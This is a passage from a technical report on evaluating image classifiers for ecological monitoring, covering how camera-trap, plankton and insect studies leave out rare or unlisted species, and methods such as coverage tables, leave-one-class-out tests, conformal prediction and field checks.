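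When the list of classes is complete, every recall has a measured value, every weight has a denominator above zero, and a change in class frequencies can be corrected with arithmetic. But those recalls hold only for organisms that look like the ones in the validation set, and at Greifensee changes in appearance lowered accuracy more than changes in frequency did. Labelling random days tests for both new classes and new appearances, because each day contains whatever is in the water. The ten test days did this only for a lake without blooms. If a bloom brings an alga that is scarce in the collection, neither the 92% nor the 77% measures how well the classifier will count it.

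## Camera traps: species left out of the evaluation

At Greifensee, the researchers left days with algal blooms out of the test. In evaluations of classifiers for camera traps, which photograph any animal that sets off a sensor, researchers more often leave out species, usually as a side effect of a sensible rule about which images to score.

### Two rules at 546 cameras

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied how well models recognise animals at one fixed camera over time. They gathered images from 546 cameras, each covering at least six months, and divided each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days. A model could learn from the labelled images up to the end of one interval, and they then tested it on the next. They started from BioCLIP 2, a general model that can name more than 800,000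 species. It compares a picture with a list of names and chooses the closest match, so a user can change the list without retraining it.

The main results depend on two rules. Each camera's list contains only the species expected there, which the researchers treat as known in advance because people who run cameras usually know the local animals. They also leave any species with fewer than ten images in an interval out of that interval's score, because a handful of images gives an unstable score. At ten randomly chosen cameras, they dropped each rule in turn. The table gives the average recall over species, in per cent.

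| Model | Both rules | List of 1,096 classes | Rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without training at the site | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| Updated after each interval | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| Trained on all intervals at once | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

An operator could not use the third model, because some of its training images would not have been taken yet. The researchers use it to show how much room for improvement there is.

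The long list contains every class in the whole benchmark, so the model can label an animal photographed in Africa as an American species. Jeon and colleagues call this setting open-set, but every animal photographed is still on the list, so no class is missing. Comparing the long list with the short one shows how much of the score comes from excluding species that can't be present, which is 45 points for the untrained model. If the short list wrongly excludes a species, that species becomes an unknown class, and the main results can't show the effect on accuracy.

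Adding the rare species lowered the first two models' scores by about ten points and the third's by more than twenty, which moved it from first place to last, so the filter affected the ranking as well as the scores. Rare species must also have been a large part of the fauna. If recall stayed the same for the common species and was zero for the rare ones, the rare ones would have to make up 24% of the species in a typical interval to lower the average from 88.3 to 66.8. If they made up 33%, the third model recognised about 24% of their images and the untrained model about 54%. Jeon and colleagues suspect that training on everything fitted the third model mainly to the common animals and weakened BioCLIP 2's existing ability to recognise the others. On average, the two most common species account for 71% of a camera's images.

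Because the filter works by interval, it is also more likely to exclude a scarce resident species than a visiting one. A species that appears in nine images every month for a year is excluded despite having 108 images, while one whose herd passes once and leaves ten images is included.

A species' absence from an interval also affects training. A model updated on images that don't include a species tends to give that species low scores, even if it recognised the species well before the update. Jeon and colleagues tried adding a constant to the outputs of absent and scarce species. At 50 cameras this raised the average recall from 79.8% to 83.7%, but they chose the constant with hindsight.

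### Whether few images justify leaving a species out

A recall R measured on n independent images has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). With five images and a true recall of 0.4, the standard error is 22 percentage points. That is too imprecise for the recall to be quoted on its own, but it does not by itself justify leaving the species out of an average.

Suppose an interval has eight common species with 50 test images and a recall of 0.8 each, and two rare species with five test images and a recall of 0.4 each. The true average recall over the ten species is 0.72.

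| | Expected average | Standard error, one interval | Standard error, mean of 12 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare species left out | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Rare species included | 0.72 | 0.035 | 0.010 |

Leaving out the rare species makes the result steadier but eight points too high. Averaging over a year reduces the random error but not the eight-point bias. If the five images come from a single visit and the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong, the standard error with rare species included rises to seven points for one interval, but is only two points for the year. Instability is therefore a weak reason to leave out rare species in a study that averages over many intervals and hundreds of cameras.

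Another option is to pool the rare species. In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 images of animals from three sites in rural Japan. They trained classifiers on the five most common species and used the remaining identified animals to test how the classifiers handle unfamiliar species. These range from badgers, with 95 images, to the varied tit, with two. Most of these species have too few images to estimate recall separately, but together they have 389, enough to measure how often a classifier flags an animal as unfamiliar.

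### Only images with a matching label

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a system that e-mails rangers when a camera photographs a species on their watch-list. It also tests DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier for 33 kinds of African animal that such a system can run. The test used 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, which the paper calls out-of-distribution because they came from collections not used in training. This makes the test unusually demanding, but Fergus sampled only images with a single label that maps to one of the classifier's classes. This rule excluded every species without a class, whether rare or common, so the results don't count the mistakes the classifier would inevitably make on those animals.

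DeepFaune-SSA named 90.1% of the animals correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.4% to 90.8%. The interval accounts for which cameras were in the test, but not for which species were left out. If animals without a class made up a tenth of the images at some site, accuracy there would be about 81%, assuming the classifier did as well on the other images as it did in the test.

Fergus lists as a limitation that the test covers 26 of the 33 classes. He also writes that overall accuracy depends on the composition of the sample because images were capped at 1,000 per class and collection, and he considers the recall of each species more transferable. He does not list animals without a class as a limitation. Recall would not reveal them, because an antelope without a class that is labelled "impala" lowers only the precision for impala.

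The usual defence of such a rule is that it lets researchers compare models with different class lists on the same images. Fergus compared four models this way.

| Model | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 33 | 90.1% |
| YOLOv10x | 34, plus people and vehicles | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 34, plus people and vehicles | 54.7% |
| SpeciesNet | more than 2,000 | 53.0% |

The images are the same for all four, but the 33 classes of one contestant decided which images those were. SpeciesNet, a global model from Google, may have names for many of the animals that the rule removed. One can check whether this matters for the ranking. If the removed animals made up a share q of the images and SpeciesNet recognised every one, the two models would tie when

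0.901(1 − q) = 0.530(1 − q) + q,

which gives a q of 0.27. So DeepFaune-SSA would stay ahead unless more than a quarter of the images showed animals outside its list. The comparison survives the exclusion, although the 90.1% may not.

The scoring also penalizes broad labels. SpeciesNet gives a label such as "bovidae family" when its confidence in a species is low, and Fergus counted these labels as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. In 31.7% of the images, the broader label was correct. For an antelope with no class in DeepFaune-SSA, a broad label would be more useful than a confident but wrong species name, but the test contains no such antelopes.

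Seven of the 33 classes had no images in the three collections, including giant pangolin and bongo, a forest antelope. DeepFaune-SSA still used both labels, calling 76 aardvarks giant pangolins and 68 elands bongos. Each collection supplied at most 1,000 aardvark images, so the system mislabelled at least one aardvark in 40 as a giant pangolin. Testing these classes matters because earlier alert projects by Fergus's group, which used other models, targeted giant pangolins in Uganda and bongos in Kenya. The classifier had a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.991 on held-out images from its own data, but the whole system scored 0.902 across the 26 classes tested on outside data. Nobody has measured how many giant pangolins it would find at a new site. Fergus argues that a false alert can at least prompt a person to look, whereas a missed animal produces no alert. That is true as long as false alerts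 are few, but where aardvarks are common and giant pangolins very rare, most pangolin alerts could show aardvarks.

Another study that used the Malawian collection allows an estimate of the share of animals outside a list. In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) gave six systems for small on-camera computers a fixed list of the ten most frequent species in each of three collections, then scored them on everything that appeared. All six got 0% on the unlisted species. At ten cameras in Malawi, one system was right on 81.4% of the listed animals and 73.8% of all animals, so about 9% of the images showed unlisted ones. The same calculation gives roughly 7% for the Serengeti and 2% to 3% for New Hampshire. These shares are probably higher than in Fergus's case, because a list of 33 would miss fewer animals than a list of ten, and Rastikerdar and colleagues chose cameras with at least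 15 species. Even with only ten names, all six systems had overall accuracies between 66.5% and 80.7%, and a reader could not tell from those figures that some species scored zero.

### Goats at the edge of the forest

DeepForestVision is a classifier for camera traps in African tropical forests, designed for cameras near the ground under closed canopy. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2027), a preprint of June 2026, extended it from 35 classes to 64. Most of the new classes split old ones. For example, "bird" became crane, duck, dove and so on. Six had no counterpart in the old list: cattle, dog, goat, hippopotamus, otter and sitatunga, a swamp antelope.

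The researchers compared the two versions on videos from three settings in and around Kibale National Park in Uganda. They scored the old version on its own coarser labels, so "bird" was correct for a crane, but they kept the animals it had no label for and counted those as errors. Their counts are enough to calculate the highest accuracy the old version could have reached in each setting.

| Setting | Videos | Showing animals the old version had no class for | Highest possible accuracy, old version | Accuracy, old version | Accuracy, new version |
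|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest interior | 17,899 | 105 at most | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Riverbanks | 1,016 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Park edge | 146 | 50 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The old version of the classifier lacked the same classes at every site, but animals from those classes were common only at the park edge, where goats made up 34% of the videos. It got the goat videos wrong and was right on about 94% of the other 96, which brought its accuracy there down to 62%. On the riverbanks, hippopotamuses and otters made up 1.5% of the videos, so the missing classes lowered its accuracy by about one point. In the forest interior, they lowered it by less than that.

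The new version's gains were correspondingly small in those two places. It also had a harder task, since labelling a crane "duck" counts as an error, whereas the old version only had to label it "bird". On the riverbanks, it reached an F1 score of 0.53 on the newly separated birds and 0.44 on hippopotamuses and otters. These low scores barely affect accuracy, because the two groups together appear in only 35 videos. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight, rose from 0.63 to 0.71, though the two versions were scored on different lists of classes.

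The cameras at the park edge are meant to warn of chimpanzees and other primates raiding crops, so the harm from a missing class depends on which label its animals receive. The old version labelled 11 of the 50 goats as primates, which would have sent people out needlessly. It also mislabelled the other 39, but with labels that don't set off the alarm. The new version raised no false alarms. It missed five of the 96 primate videos and the old version missed three, a difference too small to mean much.

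Whether 11 false alarms are many depends on the number of goats. In these videos, 93 of the old version's 104 alarms were correct. If ten goats passed for every primate and the classifier mistook goats for primates at the same rate, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

Any class added to a classifier also has to be validated. Magaldi and colleagues kept every class in their validation set, however scarce, and printed the number of images beside each score. Cranes had a recall of 1.00, based on five images. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true recall could be as low as 55%. Readers can see the image count and discount the score accordingly, but they would have seen neither if the researchers had filtered out rare species. The researchers consider their validation scores optimistic for field use, partly because nine classes had fewer than 100 images.

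The expansion worked because people already knew which animals were causing trouble. Training the classifier to recognize goats took more than 21,000 images, and nobody collects training images of an animal they don't expect.

### A test drawn from the same pool

An evaluation can omit species even when no filter removes them, as a model for British wildlife shows. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with 31 classes, released in June, that finds and names animals in a photograph in one step. The researchers randomly split 48,165 labelled animals and objects within each class, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, so even the smallest class appears in all three parts. On the tuning images, which they call the validation split, the detector reached a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.965.

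They write that a hold-out from the same pool "does not, on its own, demonstrate that performance transfers" to a new site, camera or season. They expect good results in most British conditions but say they have not proved it, and they name a labelled test at other sites as the most important next step. They are mainly concerned that detectors learn the background of particular cameras and may do worse when it changes. This kind of change in appearance lowered accuracy at Greifensee.

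The same split divides each class in fixed proportions, so the test includes every listed class that has images but can't include any unlisted species. The list has 18 mammals, including sheep, cats and dogs, but no hares, otters or stoats. A camera in a British field may well photograph a hare, and the detector might label it "rabbit". Because the test has no images of hares, it can't measure how often that would happen.

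For the final 10%, the researchers report the detector's confidence, not how often it was right. Average confidence was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every class with images. They point out that a detector can be confidently wrong. A hare mistaken for a rabbit with 0.97 confidence would be consistent with these averages. They also write in their summary that the results span all 31 classes, but the table has only 30 rows. The missing class, "Car", has no labelled examples, and the detector will never predict it in practice.

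An evaluation can include species that the model wasn't trained on. Fergus and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in Gabon, in which Whytock and colleagues held out 23,868 images from 227 camera stations. The images included species absent from the training data, and Whytock and colleagues still reported 90% accuracy. That figure includes errors on species the model could not name, while the similar 90.1% for DeepFaune-SSA does not.

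### Testing whether a model notices a new species

Some recent work tests classifiers directly on missing species. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups found in Sweden, then measured how well various scores separate these groups from unfamiliar animals. Their own score is based on whether the classifier's output agrees with the image's distance from each class average. It reached an AUROC of 0.934 for the African classifier and 0.954 for the Swedish one. Three rival scores did better than theirs on one classifier and worse on the other. The most extreme was PostMax, with 0.942 on the African animals and 0.806 on the Swedish.

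Huo and colleagues tested both classifiers on largely the same unfamiliar animals, including zebras, giraffes, baboons and ostriches, which Swedish ecologists are unlikely to find in their images. They left hares and badgers out of the Swedish test, presumably because the Swedish classes already cover them. A good score therefore shows that the classifier can tell a moose from savanna animals, but not that it would notice a deer species newly arrived in Sweden.

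In the Japanese data, the same cameras photographed both the known and the unfamiliar animals, which makes the test more realistic. Over all three regions, ordinary confidence scores gave an AUROC of 0.825, and the best method, a retrained network with Monte Carlo dropout, reached 0.955. Split by region, the confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.964 in Mie, 0.844 in Shizuoka and 0.663 in Wakayama, where a known animal looked more unfamiliar than an unknown one in about a third of pairs. Classifiers trained on two regions and tested on the third also did worst in Wakayama, identifying the five known species correctly 59% of the time, against 84% and 82% in the other regions. Inoshita and colleagues give regional figures only for simpler scores, so it is unclear whether the best method would hold up in Wakayama, and an operator there who relied on its overall 0.955 could be badly misled.

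Insect cameras face a harder version of the problem, since many insects have no scientific name yet and so can't be on any species list. Open-Insect, a 2025 benchmark, was built for this situation. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), another benchmark for species discovery, Open-Insect separates known from unknown species partly by geography and includes a test set of insects that probably belong to undescribed species. A larger training collection couldn't turn those insects into known classes, so they test whether a classifier can detect novelty more strictly than animals that a researcher has held back from training.

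*CUBE* (2026), a paper on a detection method, points out that unknown insects often share wing shapes, textures and colours with known species from the same area. The method uses images of additional species as examples of unfamiliar insects, and accounts for each one resembling only a few of the known species. It achieved the best detection so far on the Central American part of Open-Insect while still recognising the known species well. The Great Lakes classifier, by contrast, had only debris as its example of unfamiliar objects, and it mislabelled most novel algae.

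Rastikerdar and colleagues let the classifier's species list grow while the camera is running. In their system, Scout, a small classifier on the camera identifies the species it knows. A second output estimates whether an animal is missing from the current list, and if so, the camera sends the picture to GPT-5, a large OpenAI model from 2025. When GPT-5 identifies a new species, the system downloads photographs of it from the public collection iNaturalist, pastes the animals onto empty scenes from the camera site and retrains the classifier, all without human help.

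| Accuracy on species outside the initial list | Serengeti | Malawi | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems with a fixed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scout | 55.5% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 on every image | 65.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |

On the ten initial species, Scout was about as accurate as the best fixed system or slightly better, so adding new species did not make it less accurate on the old ones. It still depends on the second output to detect unfamiliar animals. In New Hampshire, the species that Scout discovered had occurred 20 times on average, and the ones it missed only three times. A typical missed species had fewer than ten images in total, so it would also have fallen below the cut-off in Jeon and colleagues' main results.

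## Building and reporting a validation set with incomplete coverage

Few monitoring programmes can collect validation images of every class before they start, because some organisms appear for only two weeks a year and others in only one year out of five. A programme can still publish how much validation evidence it has for each class, so readers can see which counts are for classes with a measured recall.

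### A row for every class

Suppose a camera photographs plankton at two sites in a lake. A person labels all 1,000 images in 40 randomly chosen samples, five from each season at each site. The table shows some of the classes in this invented example.

| Class | Training images | Validation images | Seasons and sites covered | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterionella* | 2,400 | 400, from 31 samples | All seasons, both sites | 94% (91–96%) |
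| *Dolichospermum* | 600 | 50, from 6 samples | Summer, both sites | 88% (76–95%) |
| *Ceratium* | 90 | 8, from 2 samples | Summer, north site | 87.5% (47–99.7%) |
| *Uroglena* | 120 | 0 | None | Not assessed |
| *Planktothrix* in the lake | 0 | 0 | None | Not assessed |
| *Planktothrix* in cultures | 350 | 60, from 3 cultures | Laboratory only | 98% (91–100%) |
| Anything without a class | 0 | 150, from 40 samples | All seasons, both sites | No label possible; 70% rejected (62–77%) |

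The eight images of *Ceratium* leave it almost unassessed. Seven correct labels out of eight give the same 87.5% as *Staurastrum* had in the Great Lakes test. The lower end of the interval is the recall R at which a classifier would get at least seven of eight images right only 2.5% of the time:

8R⁷(1 − R) + R⁸ = 0.025, so R = 0.47.

The upper end of the interval is the recall R at which the classifier would get seven or fewer of the eight right only 2.5% of the time. That requires 1 − R⁸ = 0.025, so R = 0.997. The classifier may therefore miss half of all *Ceratium* or almost none. Getting all eight right would have raised the lower limit only to 63%. With 70 correct out of 80, the interval would run from 78% to 94%.

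These intervals treat the images as independent, which is optimistic for eight images from two samples. The table therefore includes the number of samples, so that anyone validating by sample can see how many separate occasions a class comes from.

A coverage table also has to distinguish a recall of zero from a recall that was not assessed, because some software enters 0 for a class with no examples. *Plankton imager 10 monitoring in the southern North Sea* (Mortelmans, Decrop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in the records of a ship's plankton camera. For each kind of organism, the record contains "NA" if nobody assessed it, 0 if someone looked and did not find it, and another value if it was there.

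What a zero means in such records depends on whether people checked the images. In the North Sea study, at least two people checked each of 2.4 million images, but the publishing software also accepts unchecked predictions. A zero from unchecked predictions means only that no image received the label. The researchers had removed organisms that are rare in Belgian waters from the classifier's list, so a zero for one of those organisms is meaningful only if a person checked the images.

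### Where missing images can come from

A programme can fill gaps in the table in several ways, which provide different evidence.

| Source of images | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from each season and site | Recall, precision and frequency of the classes that turn up | More than an upper limit on the frequency of the others |
| Archived or cultured specimens | Recall on those specimens | Frequency or precision in the field |
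| Unclassifiable images | How many the classifier rejects, and which counts the rest inflate | How it treats kinds of particle not among them |
| Known classes held out in turn | How a retrained classifier treats those classes as unknowns | How the classifier in use will treat a new organism |

Only random sampling measures how often classes occur, but it is slow to find rare ones. In the invented lake, a class absent from all five winter samples at the north site could still occur in up to 45% of that site's winter samples, by the exact version of the rule of three. A programme that expects a class in a certain month can label extra samples from that month, but it should leave them out when it estimates frequencies because it chose them to find that class.

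### Half the test unclassifiable

In a Finnish study, *Towards operational phytoplankton recognition with automated high-throughput imaging*, Kraft, Velhonoja and colleagues (2022) combined seasonal sampling with unclassifiable images. They trained a classifier for an Imaging FlowCytobot at Utö, setting aside a fifth of about 63,000 labelled images in 50 classes for the test. To this test set they added an equal number of images that fitted none of the classes, such as detritus and cells too indistinct to identify. The average F1 score, weighted by class size, was 0.95.

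They then took one sample a week throughout 2021, added some from seasons when they expected scarce classes to appear, and labelled every image. The classifier's F1 score on these 59 samples was 0.82.

Part of the explanation is that a half-and-half mix was still too easy. The 59 natural samples contained about 151,000 images, and 94,028 of them (62%) fitted none of the 50 classes. The proportions of the known classes also mattered. *Pyramimonas*, a small green alga, had an F1 score of 0.48 in the test and 0.47 in the natural samples, so the test measured its difficulty well. But it made up only 2% of the identifiable images in the test, compared with 15% in the natural samples. Even if every class had kept its test score, the natural proportions would have lowered the average to about 0.88.

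The rest of the fall, from 0.88 to 0.82, comes from lower scores within the classes. Kraft and colleagues attribute this mainly to borderline images, which resemble several classes. Such images are common in water but scarce in labelled collections, because people include only the pictures they are sure about. Adding unclassifiable images doesn't make up for the missing borderline ones, since a blurred *Pyramimonas* that an expert can barely recognise still belongs to a known class.

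The study reports its gaps clearly. Ten of the 50 classes had fewer than ten images in the natural samples, and their scores appear as "ND" (not determined) next to the number of images. Two of the ten, the calibration beads and the dinoflagellate *Prorocentrum cordatum*, had no images. *P. cordatum* had scored 0.84 on 55 images in the earlier test. Readers can see from the ND entry that no natural sample supports that 0.84, which they could not tell from the overall score of 0.82.

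*High throughput in situ imaging reveals widely occurring diel vertical migration* used unclassifiable images from these 59 samples in its Skagerrak test, in which 28 of 42 classes had an F1 score above 0.80. These images fit none of the Finnish classes used at Utö, but the Skagerrak class list is different. The test could therefore have been too hard, because some of the images may show organisms that the Skagerrak classifier named correctly but was marked wrong for. It could also have been too easy, because the Skagerrak is much saltier than the Baltic and the borrowed images can't include marine organisms that don't live at Utö.

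The 48 classes that the researchers had dropped because each had fewer than 50 images may have been a better source. They could have supplied up to about 2,350 images of organisms that came from the region but had no label in the classifier.

### Why specimens do not give precision

The 60 images of cultured *Planktothrix* in the coverage table show that the classifier recognises the genus as it looks in a flask. Their number doesn't indicate how common the genus is in the lake, because the programme chose how many to take.

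They can't give its precision either, for the same reason. Suppose the classifier labels 59 of the 60 correctly but also gives the label to ten of the 1,000 lake images, none of which shows *Planktothrix*. If the two sets are pooled, precision is 59 out of 69, or 86%. Adding photographs of another 60 cultured filaments, with the same result, would raise it to 92% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

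The two sets are more useful apart. The cultures give the recall, r, at least for cultured filaments. The lake images give f, the share of other images that wrongly receive the label, which is 1% here. One can measure f even when the class is missing. If p is the class's share of images in the lake, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Precision is 33% if the share p is 0.5% and 84% if p is 5%. Someone still has to estimate p from the lake.

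If staff find archived images of *Planktothrix* by searching for those that the classifier being tested gave that label, its recall on them will be 100%, because the search leaves out every image the classifier missed. They should start from an independent record, such as the dates on which a microscope count found the alga, and look through all the images from those days.

### Holding out classes in turn

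An evaluator can imitate either kind of missing class by holding out a known one. If the evaluator removes only the labelled images outside the training set, the held-out class imitates an unvalidated class, because the classifier has still been trained on it. Octadion and colleagues did this to test their thresholds. To imitate an unknown class, the evaluator must also remove the training images and retrain the classifier.

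A leave-one-class-out test holds out each class in turn and measures how often a classifier trained on the others rejects its images. With 30 classes, the evaluator trains 30 classifiers, each on 29 classes, and tests each one on images of the missing class. The evaluator records the 30 rejection rates and the labels that the accepted images received. The evaluator has to choose the rejection threshold without using the held-out class, or the test will be too easy.

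An average of the 30 rates can hide the most important result, the few classes with low rates. If the classifiers reject 90% of the images for 25 classes and only 20% for the other five, the average is 78%. Those five classes probably resemble some class that remained in training, and a new species with a close relative on the list could likewise be labeled as that relative. All 30 rates are therefore worth publishing, each with its most frequent wrong labels.

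Which classes are held out together also matters. Holding out one of two similar species tests whether the classifier labels it as the other, while holding out both tests the classifier on something less familiar, which may be easier to reject. Images already used to train a reject class, like the Great Lakes debris, can't serve as unknowns in either test.

Holding out classes and retraining has two limits that more runs don't remove. It tests the retrained classifiers rather than the one that will go into use. Every held-out class was also common and distinctive enough for someone to have collected images of it, and the next unknown organism may not be.

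### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any classifier. It returns a prediction set that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so it might seem to avoid these difficulties.

A common version uses calibration images, which are labelled images kept out of training. Each image's score is one minus the classifier's confidence in the true class. When the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 images, this is the 90th score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

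The guarantee holds if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population in no particular order. It is an average over images, so common classes dominate it. If 95% of images show class A and 5% show class B, prediction sets that contain the true label for 94% of A images and only 14% of B images reach 90% coverage overall.

Large collections show the same pattern. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses Pl@ntNet-300K, which has 1,081 plant species. Standard prediction sets, designed to include the true label 90% of the time overall, contained 1.57 labels on average, but for 421 species they included the true label less than half the time. The figure for any single species is rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images.

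A guarantee for each class requires a separate threshold calculated from that class's own examples. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum as 1/α − 1 examples, where α is the permitted error rate, or nine examples for 90% sets. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the label goes into every set. The guarantee then holds for that class, but the label's presence gives no information about the image. For the plants, sets built with per-class thresholds left no species below 50% but contained 780 labels on average. A compromise that divides each confidence score by the species' frequency in the training data reduced the average to 2.57 labels but left 180 species below 50%.

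Octadion and colleagues predict thresholds from a classifier's weights, so even a class with no calibration images gets a finite threshold. But the guarantee still holds only on average over the labelled classes. The researchers used only about a tenth of each predicted correction, because applying the corrections in full reduced the coverage of the worst class by 0.58.

Those methods all assume that the class is on the list. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, deal with classes that nobody has seen. They prove that if new classes make up 20% of future images, ordinary 90% sets will contain the true label between 70% and 80% of the time. Their remedy is an extra label, the "joker", which stands for every unseen class. To decide when to include it, they use a version of the Good–Turing estimate,

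(n₁ + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of labelled images and n₁ the number of classes that occur exactly once.

Suppose there are 999 labelled images, 49 of which are the only example of their class. The formula gives an estimate of 5%. If the user allows a 2% chance of wrongly leaving out the joker, this estimate on its own is above the limit, so every set has to include the joker. Xie and colleagues also use the image's appearance. They compare the new image with the 49 single examples and leave out the joker if at most 19 of them look at least as much like a common class as the new image does. The guarantee for the whole set holds with any classifier.

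In tests on photographs of celebrities, many of whom were absent from the labelled data, the method met its 80% target while ordinary sets fell short. However, the version that worked best has no exact guarantee for a finite sample. In simulations where new classes were very rare, it also left the joker out of every set, so the sets never covered a new class even though average coverage was correct.

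The main obstacle for a monitor is exchangeability, which fails if the labelled sample comes from winter and the unlabelled one from July. Xie and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. Choosing the collection by class causes a different problem. If every class has at least 50 images, n₁ is 0 and the formula gives 0.1% for 999 images, so with the same 2% allowance the joker would never appear.

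Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that unlabelled images can't in general repair the thresholds for each class after an unrestricted shift. Two lakes could yield the same collection of images but differ in which images belong to which class. The researchers propose a labelled audit at the new place or time. For K classes, it gives a finite threshold for each class only if the class has at least

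log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α)

labelled images, where δ is the permitted chance that any of the guarantees fails. For 35 classes, 90% sets and a δ of 5%, that means 69 images of each. If a class makes up 0.3% of the images, someone would have to label about 23,000 random images to find 69 of it.

Prediction sets can help a person who checks them, but labels are still needed from each season. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) likewise calls for recalibration on new data in hospitals after a shift in the images or the label frequencies.

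### Checks once the classifier is in use

The most direct check is for a person to keep labelling random images. Suppose someone labels 200 a month, each from a different sample. A new class that makes up 1% of images has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a month's labels, but one that makes up 0.1% has only an 18% chance. The person should label each image before seeing the classifier's label. At Utö, annotators worked from the classifier's predictions, which saves time but may lead them to accept a plausible mistake.

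Drawing some images separately from each label finds absorption faster. In the worked example with species A, B and C, C made up 20% of all images but 40% of those labelled B. Ten random images from the whole collection would include no C about 11% of the time, compared with less than 1% for ten random images from label B.

Rejected images need a separate review. In the Finnish samples, the classifier recognised only 32% of the images of the alga *Pyramimonas* and rejected most of the others, which made its count too low by nearly two thirds. Checking only the accepted images would not have revealed this, because 88% of those labelled *Pyramimonas* were correct.

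Mortelmans and colleagues direct their reviewers to less certain predictions instead. Their software marks a prediction as safe if its confidence is above 0.999 and exceeds the runner-up's by more than 0.9. If the scores add up to one, the second condition is redundant, because the runner-up must have less than 0.001. The researchers call these thresholds heuristic. The rule saves work, but it misses unknown organisms that the classifier names with near certainty, so some of the predictions marked safe also need review.

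The same applies to whole samples that the software sets aside. The North Sea system first classifies 200 images from each ten-minute recording and quarantines the recording if it labels more than 40% of them as bubbles. Its precision for bubbles is above 99% on the tested images. But if the network misclassified an unfamiliar round organism as bubbles during a bloom, the system would quarantine the recordings that showed the organism. Checking a few quarantined recordings each month would reveal this.

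A programme can also decide in advance what will trigger a new validation. One trigger is the start of a season, or the opening of a site, that the coverage table does not include. Another is a rise in the count of a class marked "not assessed". In the invented lake, staff might check every image labelled *Uroglena* until they have confirmed 50. These images would measure only precision, because recall also depends on the *Uroglena* that received other labels. Staff should also run a check when the lamp, camera or classifier version changes, or when the share of rejected images changes suddenly, with limits based on that share's normal day-to-day variation.

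Classifiers change often. Kraft and colleagues found that their first thresholds were not optimal for natural samples and expected to revise them as labelled data accumulated. Because the system stores its predictions, it can easily recalculate the older counts. By the time of *High throughput in situ imaging reveals widely occurring diel vertical migration*, the classifier at Utö had grown from 50 classes to 106, including some for detritus. Each new class needs its own row in the table and its own validation images.

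### What standards and law require

European guidance on automatic pollen monitors, written as a basis for a future standard, recommends reporting some of this information, including every kind of particle that an algorithm was trained to identify. It also recommends an F1 score above 0.9, where possible, for each kind of pollen or fungal spore, and calls for at least two years of data from automatic and manual counters at the same place. The trials in Munich and Melbourne each lasted less than five months, and the five Swiss series all came from 2024.

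The guidance does not require validation examples from the field for every class. The F1 scores can come from material held back from training, with similar numbers of each kind of pollen, so precision in the field may differ. The two years of manual counts would cover more seasons but still contain no water droplets. The guidance suggests that a category for unknown particles may be useful but includes no method for testing it.

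Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The Act's "testing data" corresponds to what this report calls the validation set. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must identify gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

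Most plankton, pollen and wildlife monitors fall outside this duty. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The list also covers safety components in the supply of water, so an algal monitor that controls treatment at a waterworks might qualify. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

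Article 10 does not require coverage of each class either. A regulator could argue that a data set is not representative if it lacks a class the system will encounter every summer, but the article sets no minimum number of images per class and does not require a coverage table. A programme that wants such a rule has to adopt its own, for example by withholding the count of any class marked "not assessed" in its coverage table.
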